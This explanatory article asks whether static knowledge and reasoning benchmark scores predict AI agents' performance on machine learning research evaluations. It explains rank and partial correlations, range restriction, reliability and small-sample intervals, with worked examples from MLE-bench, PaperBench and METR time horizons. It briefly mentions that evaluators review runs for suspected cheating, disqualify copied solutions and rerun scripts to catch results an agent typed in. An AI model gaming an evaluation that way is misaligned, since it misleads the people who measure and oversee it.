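# Do General Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks Predict How Well AI Does Machine Learning Research?

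## The two kinds of test, and what it means for one to predict the other

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, come in two broad kinds. A static benchmark is a list of questions. The model answers each in a single response, and a program marks the answers. In an agentic evaluation, the model works over many steps with tools, such as a terminal, and is scored on what it has produced by the end. Some agentic evaluations use tasks from machine learning, such as training models, replicating published papers and running experiments. These research evaluations give the most direct evidence of whether AI can do the work of the people who build it.

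A static question costs about a cent to run, while one pass through a research evaluation can use more than a thousand hours of computing time. It would be convenient if scores on static questions (the predictor) could stand in for scores on research evaluations (the target). Whether they can do so depends partly on what "predict" means.

### Static benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) dates from 2020 and covers 57 school, university and professional subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions. An economics question might describe a rise in the price of coffee that leads people to buy more tea, and offer four terms for how the two goods are related. Anyone who remembers the textbook can pick the correct answer, "substitutes".

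GPQA Diamond is much harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 198 questions so that non-specialists would mostly fail even with a search engine. A typical chemistry question gives the reagents for a multistep synthesis and asks how many distinct hydrogen signals the final compound would show in a magnetic resonance spectrum. The model must work out each intermediate product to answer. Each question has four options, so random guessing still scores about 25%.

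Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and guessing adds almost nothing to a score. An easy problem of this type is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 5 nor 7 (there are 686). A year's contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

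### One agent run, from instruction to score

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a test of the other kind. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. In one of them, the task is to detect cancer in microscope images of tissue. The original competition supplied about 220,000 labelled images, and Chan and colleagues set aside about a fifth of them as a new test set.

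The agent starts with written instructions to read the competition's description, train a model on the supplied data, apply it to the test images, and save its predictions in a file named submission.csv. It has 24 hours and a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). A sensible agent looks at a few images, writes a training script, runs it, fixes any errors, and then tries variations until time runs out. It may send its file to a checking program, which reports whether the format is valid but not how the predictions score. At the end, grading code computes the competition's own accuracy measure and finds where the result would have placed on the human leaderboard. In a competition with a thousand or more teams, the top tenth earns at least a bronze medal. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

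In these tests, a model gets no credit for a correct idea unless it submits a valid file. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, produced a valid submission in only 55% of its runs in the best setup that Chan and colleagues tried. Static benchmarks have no real counterpart to this failure.

A language model by itself only produces text, so its research score also depends on its scaffold, the program that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which is built for Kaggle competitions, and in 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out, whereas runs in the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. The model's MMLU score was the same in all three scaffolds, but its highest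 medal rate was about ten times its lowest. No static score could have predicted all three rates, so a forecast needs to take the scaffold into account.

Elicitation is the wider term for work on the scaffold, prompts and computing budget to draw out a model's best performance. Budget alone can change a result substantially. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, scored 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% when they counted the best of eight. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its score less, from 8.7% to 11.8%. Newer systems have long since surpassed these 2024 results, but scores still depend on setup.

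### Contamination, saturation and the time horizon

Contamination is one of two faults that can distort a score on either kind of test. It inflates a score because the model saw the test material, or solutions to it, during training. Winners of Kaggle competitions often publish their methods, so Chan and colleagues checked for contamination in two ways. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each competition, using the probability it assigned to the text of the competition page and of popular discussion posts, and found no link between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the tasks came from, and the medal rate went from 8.5% to 8.4%. These results are fairly reassuring about one model on one benchmark, but Chan and colleagues offer no guarantee for later models. If a model has memorised the static questions but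 not the research tasks, a forecast of its research performance based on its static score will be too high.

A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it, so it no longer separates them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that illustrates the problem. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the three collections the tasks come from: RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering), HCAST (longer software tasks, some of them in machine learning) and SWAA (short computer tasks). The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes.

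METR can find the point of even odds only if the model fails some tasks, and by February 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval for its horizon of 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable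 Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Why people want the prediction

Cost is the most obvious reason. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building cheap substitutes for agentic tests. It estimated the cost of running one item from each of several tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. An MMLU question cost 0.6 cents, a GPQA question 0.9 cents and an AIME problem 1.5 cents. A GAIA task, in which an agent answers a question by browsing the web and using tools, cost 38 cents. A SWE-bench Verified task, in which an agent fixes a real bug in open-source software, cost $1.19, or about 130 times as much as a GPQA question.

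The two kinds of test differ less in total cost than in cost per question or task. At these rates, GPQA Diamond costs under $2 and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $600. But MMLU, which has roughly 28,000 questions by Song and colleagues' count, would cost almost $170, more than the $63 or so for GAIA's 165 tasks. A static test is therefore cheap if it is short or if evaluators run only a sample of its questions.

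Research evaluations are even more expensive to run. A single pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and o1-preview processed 127.5 million tokens (fragments of words) and generated 15 million during one pass. Time horizon evaluations are also slow. Each involves around a thousand runs, repairs to broken tasks, and human review of suspected cheating, and METR estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more per model. In the spring of 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. A usable prediction would provide an estimate for such models on the day of release.

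A second motive is early warning. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance faster than companies and governments can prepare for them, and some developers' safety policies address this possibility. Anthropic's threshold, as summarised in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has reached such a threshold. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Public benchmark scores are among the few signals that everyone can see, so it matters how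 well they predict research ability.

The third use is choosing which models to test in full. A developer with dozens of half-trained versions of a model, or a customer with a shortlist of finished ones, cannot put each through days of agentic testing. Song and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates with a quick proxy first and running the full evaluation only on those that look competitive.

### Three senses of "predict"

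The customer with a shortlist needs the models in the right order. A safety team that must act when a model reaches, say, 50% on a research evaluation needs an estimate of the score itself. Anyone planning ahead needs to know by what date some model will reach that score. A benchmark that predicts one of these well may not predict the others, and a small invented example shows how much the first two can differ.

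Suppose someone has compared older models and found that a model's research score is roughly its static score minus 40 points. They can then use this rule to predict the research scores of five new models from their static scores.

| Model | Static score (%) | Predicted research score (%) | Actual research score (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
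| C | 70 | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Take the order first. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings of the same models, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (reversed). The usual version is Spearman's rho. With no ties, one takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, squares the differences, adds them up, and computes

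ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models. In the table E, D and A hold the same rank on both tests, while B and C change places. The squared differences therefore add up to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A customer who bought the model with the best static score would have bought the best researcher.

The same predictions are poor as estimates. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of sign, is 20 points. The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, is 21.6 points. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Five misses of 10 points each give 10 on both measures, but one miss of 50 points and four perfect predictions give a mean absolute error of 10 and a root mean squared error of 22.4. The root mean squared error is therefore more useful to someone who can tolerate many small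 errors but not one large one.

R-squared is the share of the variation in the target that a fitted predictor accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared prediction errors to the sum of the squared distances of the actual scores from their average. A new line fitted to the five models after their scores were known has an R-squared of 0.68, while the original rule has an R-squared of −3.4. A negative value means that the predictions did worse overall than guessing the average, here 10%, for every model.

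The gap between 0.68 and −3.4 is the reason to use a held-out test, which checks a fitted prediction on models that were not used to fit it. A common form leaves out one model at a time. Song and colleagues, with 14 models, fitted their predictor on 13, predicted the fourteenth, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. This guards against a line that fits only the data used to draw it. It is still easier than real forecasting, because the 13 may include models newer than the one left out. A stricter test fits the predictor on older models and checks it on later ones.

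Predictions can also be close to the actual scores without showing how the models rank. If five models all score between 40% and 42% on a research evaluation, a guess of 41% for each is never off by more than a percentage point, but it gives all five the same rank. Rank correlations tend to fall for a related reason when models are close in ability, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

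Predicting when a model will reach a given research score adds a step, because one must forecast how the predictor will rise over time and then convert that forecast into the target score. Errors in the conversion make the predicted date wrong. Suppose the best static score in the invented example rises by 10 points a year from model A to model E. The rule gives a predicted research score of 30% at model C, but the actual score doesn't reach 30% until model E, two years later.

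Forecasters can skip the conversion and extend the trend of the target itself, but these forecasts can also be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a prediction Cotra made on January 14, 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. By November, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about a work week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If a work week is 40 hours, that matches Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR had changed its task suite in the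 meantime.

Even a smooth trend in time horizons may not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that treat every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress will get some dates wrong.

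## Measuring how far two rankings of models agree

Much of the published evidence on whether one benchmark can stand in for another consists of rank correlations. A rank correlation can be computed in a line of code, but it takes longer to decide which scores to include and to work out whether a high correlation would hold for the models that a customer or a safety team wants to compare.

### From two lists of scores to one number

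Only models with scores on both tests can enter the comparison, and both scores must belong to the same version of the model. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares text-search systems on full-size and miniature versions of the same tests, includes a system only if a single revision of the official results covers every task. It does not fill gaps with scores from other revisions, because the settings may have changed between them. This rule left 18 to 24 systems in each comparison.

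Both scores for a model should also come from the same reasoning setting. Many current models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, and a GPQA score at high effort paired with an agentic score at low effort doesn't describe any single configuration. Leaderboards often list each setting as a separate row, but two settings of one model are not independent pieces of evidence. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026, which had 548 such rows. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, and removing repeats left 89 distinct models. For research scores, the scaffold has to match as well, since GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench varied tenfold between scaffolds.

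The formula for Spearman's rho based on squared rank differences assumes that no models tie. If some do, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks:

ρ = cov(*R*₁, *R*₂) / (*s*₁ × *s*₂),

where cov is the covariance of the two lists and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations.

Some studies report Kendall's tau instead. It takes every possible pair of models and counts the pairs that both tests put in the same order (*C*) and those they put in opposite orders (*D*). Without ties,

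τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Ndzomga (2026) notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that (tau + 1)/2 is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of models is in the right order. The five invented models A to E form ten pairs, and only B and C change places, so tau is 0.8 and 90% of the pairs are in the right order. Rho for the same models is 0.9. Tau is usually lower than rho, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

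*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) points out two weaknesses of rho. Its value depends on how many items are ranked, so swapping the top two of five models gives 0.9, but swapping the top two of fifty gives 0.9999. Rho also treats a mistake at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top. Someone who only wants the best model should check the first few places separately.

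A study that reports a correlation should also show how easily the result could have been different. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes inside a company, does this well. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation (rho) of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. A permutation test, which shuffles one set of scores thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a correlation at least as high, gave a p-value of 0.0002. Yet leaving out two of the real changes, both at American banks, lowered rho to 0.73. The study also tried cruder predictors, including price per output token, which put 67% of pairs of models in the right order. A benchmark that costs money to run should predict better than price does.

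### Epoch AI's correlation study

Epoch AI applied this kind of analysis to the results in its Benchmarking Hub. Few models there have results on every benchmark, so the study kept only a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. That left 15 benchmarks (the page's opening summary gives 17). The median rank correlation across their 105 pairs was 0.73.

Epoch AI then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A later paragraph on the page reverses these two figures, but the summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 for pairs within a category. The difference is small, so a mathematics score is almost as good a guide to a model's rank in coding as another coding score is. This is encouraging for predicting research performance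 from general tests. However, the categories group benchmarks by subject and do not separate static benchmarks from agentic ones, so the study gives no figure for pairs of one static and one agentic benchmark.

The study also compared each benchmark with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite that places models on one scale using results from many benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.90, and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI says high values are to be expected because the index includes all of these benchmarks. Zhu ran a fairer test that excluded the target benchmark from the predictor. It predicted each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from a plain average of the other eleven in the set. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on models left out of the fit. Some of the eleven were also agentic, so the result doesn't show how well static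 tests alone predict these scores.

Epoch AI notes that many of the correlations rest on few models, and that those models are not a random selection. The correlations also depend on how widely the models' release dates are spread. The METR Time Horizons data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to disagree. The median correlation of 0.73 therefore combines comparisons where agreement is easy to get with others where it is harder.

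### Release date can inflate a correlation

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two tests can rank models similarly even if scores on the two tests are unrelated among models of the same age.

Suppose that a static benchmark and a research evaluation correlate at 0.85 across models from several years. The static score correlates with release date at 0.9 and the research score at 0.8. If date were the only link between the tests, they would correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The partial correlation subtracts this amount and rescales what is left. With *x* for the static score, *y* for the research score and *t* for the date,

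*r*(*xy* given *t*) = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓₜ × *r*ᵧₜ) / √((1 − *r*ₓₜ²)(1 − *r*ᵧₜ²))

= (0.85 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) ≈ 0.50.

You can also get the same number by fitting a line through each set of scores against release date, taking the residuals (how far each model lies above or below the line), and correlating the two sets of residuals. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses this method to test whether a language model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset also does well on another. It removes the effect of performance on familiar data instead of release date, since stronger models do better on everything.

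The drop can be smaller in real data than in the invented case. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied models released between 2019 and 2025. Among 19 of these models with scores on five static benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer found that removing a straight-line trend over time lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and every pair remained positively correlated. So, at least for this small group, the improvement of newer models explains only part of the agreement between static tests.

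How a control variable enters the calculation can matter as much as whether it is included. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examines which pairs of models tend to fail on the same questions, controlling for the models' capability. The partial rank correlation of interest was −0.08 with capability entered as a linear term and −0.15 with it entered as ranks. The values differed because the underlying relationship was curved. Benchmark scores often follow S-shaped curves over time, so it makes sense to rank release dates too when controlling for them in a rank correlation.

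A static benchmark can still be useful when its partial correlation is low. As Zhu stresses, later models really are better, and adjusting for release date removes that improvement along with everything else that changed. A customer choosing between two models released in the same month needs the adjusted figure. Someone who wants to know whether next year's models will do better research has good reason to use the unadjusted one, as long as scores on the two tests keep rising together.

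### Comparing only similar models lowers it

The customer with two recent models also faces range restriction. A static test that separates weak models from strong ones may still fail to separate the strong ones from each other.

Let the correlation across all models be 0.9, and let the standard deviation of the static scores be 20 points. Among frontier models it is only 6 points, or 0.3 of its former size. If the relationship between the tests is a straight line, and research scores scatter around that line as widely as before, the correlation becomes

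*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²),

where *u* is the ratio of the new spread to the old. Here that is 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.0729), or about 0.53.

One can see where the loss comes from by splitting up the variation in research scores. In the full group the static score accounts for 81% of it (0.9 squared) and the remaining 19% is scatter. Shrinking the spread of the static scores to 0.3 cuts the 81 units to 0.09 × 81, or 7.3, but leaves the 19 units of scatter untouched. The static score now accounts for 7.3 of 26.3 units, or 28%, and the square root of 0.28 is 0.53. The benchmark has not become any less accurate. The differences it has to detect have become smaller. (The formula holds exactly for Pearson correlations, and for rank correlations it is an approximation.)

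Range restriction may explain a fall in correlation in Krakauer's data. On four older static benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven released in the next six months, and 0.43 among four released after that. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise, with the new reasoning models gaining a lead in mathematics and science. But the later models also scored closer to the maximum on these tests, and a narrower range of scores would lower the correlation too. Four models are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

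A result can still hold in a narrower group of models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared groups of correlations, then repeated nine of those comparisons separately for older and newer models. Eight held for both, and several were stronger among the newer models. If there are enough models, splitting the sample this way is a useful check that needs no formula.

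Applying the corrections for date and range one after the other would be a mistake, because removing the date trend already removes much of the spread in ability. Part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.50 in the earlier example is therefore due to range restriction.

### Unreliable scores lower it too

Every benchmark score contains some luck, because another set of questions or another run would have given a slightly different result. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. If the errors on the two tests are independent, then

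observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*).

Noise in either score tends to lower the correlation observed between them, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose the static benchmark score has a reliability of 0.95, because it averages over hundreds of questions, and the research score has a reliability of only 0.6. A true correlation of 0.9 would then appear as 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.6), or about 0.68, and even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.75. A low correlation may therefore reflect a noisy research evaluation rather than a poor predictor.

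The formula requires the reliability of agentic scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates this, mainly from 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks. The attempts come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that evaluates agents under standardised conditions. They cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting separately. The data have large gaps, since only nine models appear on every benchmark and each benchmark has just two or three scaffolds.

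Each attempt either succeeds or fails. Hardy and colleagues treat the log-odds of success as a sum of separate effects. Some belong to the task, the model or the scaffold alone: one task is harder than another, and one model is stronger. Others belong to combinations, such as a model that does unusually well on a certain task or fits a certain scaffold. They then estimate how much each effect varies. When the aim is to rank models with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds,

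reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × scaffold)/*s* + *V*(rest)/(*t* × *s*)],

where *V* stands for variance. The difficulty of the tasks and the general quality of the scaffolds do not appear. A hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every model equally in this calculation and so leaves their order alone.

Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms in the denominator, but not the one for a model's fit with its scaffold. In an invented example, the variances are 1 for the model, 2 for model × task, 1 for model × scaffold and 3.3 for the rest. Fifty tasks and two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.64. With two scaffolds, 500 tasks raise it only to 0.66, and no number of tasks can raise it above 0.67. Fifty tasks and four scaffolds give 0.77, with a fifth as many runs as 500 tasks and two scaffolds.

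The estimates from real data follow the same pattern. The table below shows them for six of the nine benchmarks. In the last column, each item ranked is a model paired with a scaffold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for ranking models | The same with unlimited tasks | Reliability for ranking model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
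| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data-driven science) | 102 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software bugs) | 50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 165 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Online-Mind2Web has the most tasks in the table but the lowest reliability for ranking models. Across all nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise this reliability by less than 0.1. Pairs of model and scaffold are easier to rank reliably, because a good fit between the two then counts as a real advantage. A static benchmark measures the model alone, so it can predict the research rankings only to the extent that models keep the same order across scaffolds.

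Ndzomga found that on the same leaderboard and one other, rankings based on a subset of tasks stayed close to the full rankings, even for scaffolds that weren't used to choose the subset. With the best selection method for each benchmark, rho averaged 0.92, while R-squared for predicting the scores themselves was only 0.65. Both rankings came from the same runs, so each model had the same scaffold in both. The results therefore show that a few tasks can replace many, but not whether a model would keep its rank in a new scaffold.

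Reliability also depends on which models are compared. Hardy and colleagues point out that a cluster of similar frontier models lowers reliability even when the benchmark is good, for the same reason that range restriction lowers a correlation. CORE-Bench Hard has the widest range of accuracies of the nine benchmarks, which probably raises its reliability. The reliability estimates are uncertain because two or three scaffolds are too few to represent scaffolds in general. For agreement between the rankings that different scaffolds produce on Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58. Correcting an observed correlation for unreliability means dividing it by the square root of such a figure, which over this interval would multiply the correlation by anywhere from about 1.3 to 16.

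Using several benchmarks works better than lengthening one. For a fixed number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from all nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These figures concern ability across many kinds of agentic tasks. One of the nine benchmarks covers airline customer service, which is of doubtful value for ranking models as machine learning researchers. For that purpose, the equivalent step would be to combine several research evaluations.

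### Few models leave a wide interval

Research evaluations are expensive, so studies often have scores for only a handful of models. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation begins with Fisher's transformation,

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)).

On this scale the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of models, *n*. For Spearman's rho, an approximate 95% interval is

*z* ± 1.96 × √(1.06 / (*n* − 3)),

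and one converts each end back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1). For an observed correlation of 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's study, *z* is 0.93. With ten models the margin is 0.76, so the interval on the *z* scale runs from 0.17 to 1.69.

| Number of models | Approximate 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.16 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.49 to 0.87 |

With only five models, the minimum for a pair of benchmarks in Epoch AI's study, the true relationship could be anything from moderate disagreement to near-perfect agreement. Even with thirty models, it could be only moderate. The confidence intervals also assume that the models are independent draws, so they are too narrow when the sample includes several versions from one developer or several settings of one model. The median correlation across the 105 pairs is less noisy than the correlation for any single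 pair, but the pairs are far from independent because they share many of the same models.

Hardy and colleagues had this problem when they compared average scores on the nine leaderboard benchmarks with scores on four outside agentic tests. For τ²-bench Core, a customer-service test, they had both scores for only six models, and Kendall's tau was 0.33 (interval −0.52 to 0.85). For SWE-bench Verified they had 20 models, and tau was 0.57 (interval 0.31 to 0.75). They then replaced the averages with estimates of model strength that allow for differences in task, scaffold and benchmark. Agreement rose for all four tests, from a mean of 0.46 to 0.79, as one would expect after removing noise. But when they resampled the models to test the improvement, all four intervals included zero.

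Two unrelated rankings of only a few models can agree closely by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those agree with a given ranking at a rho of 0.9 or more: the ranking itself and the four that swap two neighbours. An unrelated benchmark therefore has a 1 in 24 chance of reaching 0.9. People looking for a predictor usually try more than one benchmark. Among 20 unrelated static benchmarks, about one on average would reach 0.9 against a research evaluation of five models, and a search for the best predictor would pick it. The high correlation is little evidence that the chosen benchmark predicts research performance unless it also holds for models that were not used to choose the benchmark.

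## Rankings on machine learning engineering and paper replication

A rank correlation needs many models, but research evaluations have rarely run that many under equal conditions. Three of the best-known evaluations test related kinds of work. In MLE-bench, an agent trains models for old Kaggle competitions. In PaperBench, it rebuilds a machine learning paper's experiments from scratch, and in CORE-Bench, it gets a paper's own code to run again and reports the results. On all three, changing a model's scaffold has changed its score by more than the gap between it and the closest other model, which limits how well any static benchmark score could predict the ranking.

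### MLE-bench: four models in one scaffold

In MLE-bench, an agent earns a medal if its predictions would have ranked high enough among the human teams. Bronze requires a finish in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams entered, in the top 100 when 250 to 999 did, and in the top 10% in larger competitions. Chan and colleagues require the predictions to come from a model the agent has trained, so it can't submit labels from memory. They also disqualify code that closely resembles published solutions.

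Four language models ran in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. The last column below divides each model's medal rate by its rate of valid submission files.

| Model (in AIDE) | Valid file (% of attempts) | Medal (% of attempts) | Medals per 100 valid files |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8 | 16.9 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 8.7 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3 | 3.0 | 11 |

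The models rank in the same order by medals won as by valid files submitted. o1-preview won medals almost twice as often as GPT-4o, but only 1.3 times as often when both had submitted a valid file. More than half of its advantage (in ratio terms) therefore came from submitting valid files more often.

Four models are too few for a useful correlation with GPQA Diamond or any other static test. An unrelated test has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the medal ranking exactly. The order of the two middle models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also uncertain, because their scores are 1.1 points apart and the standard error of Claude's score is 1.8. All four models came out between June and September 2024, so they can't be used to compare the correlation across a wider group of models with the correlation within a narrow one.

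The scaffold experiment in the same paper used only GPT-4o. It shows how far one model's score can move, but not whether two models would trade places. Some of the movement came from plain design faults. The weakest scaffold, MLAB, often opened files thousands of lines long and filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. (MLAB's medal rate is 0.8% in the paper and 1.6% on the public leaderboard, so the gap between the best and worst scaffold may be nearer fivefold than tenfold.)

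### PaperBench: two scaffolds, two winners

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets a paper, some clarifications from its authors, internet access and a machine with one GPU, but may not look at the authors' code. It must write a complete codebase, including a script that regenerates the paper's results. In the main experiment, it had up to 12 hours. The evaluators then run the script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

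Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors, that divides the replication into pass-or-fail requirements. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total. Some cover whether the code for a step looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the result matches the paper. The requirements form a tree with a weight at every branch, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, suppose a rubric has two branches with weights 3 and 1. If a submission meets half of the equally weighted requirements in the first branch and all of those in the second, it scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4, or 62.5%.

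The language model o3-mini does the marking because a human expert would need tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues estimate that one pass with OpenAI's o1 costs about $8,000, plus roughly $1,300 for marking.

Six models share one scaffold, BasicAgent, and three of them also ran in a second, IterativeAgent. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Released | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) | Accuracy as a judge (F1) |
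|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 21.0 | 16.1 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 6.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 4.1 | – | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 3.2 | – | – |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 0.83 |

The BasicAgent scaffold lets a model end its own run. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting either that the replication was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. IterativeAgent removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work in small steps. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent and trailed it by 8.3 with IterativeAgent. The standard errors are all below one point, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the reversal.

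No static benchmark could have matched both rankings, and the results don't show which one is fair. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and suspect that Claude would have scored higher again in a version of BasicAgent changed only to prevent early stopping.

Persistence matters in later models too. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a similar test that uses astrophysics papers, the best of seven agents had a median running time more than 12 times that of the worst. The time limit can also change who scores higher. When o1 had 36 hours on PaperBench, it made most of its gains in the first hour. It led researchers with machine learning training early on but fell behind them after 24 hours.

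All six PaperBench models came out within about six months of each other, and the newer ones did no better. The rank correlation between release date and BasicAgent score, calculated here from the table, is −0.6, which could easily be chance with so few models. Any static benchmark's correlation with PaperBench scores would also be hard to distinguish from chance, since with six models it would have to reach about 0.83 to have less than a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance.

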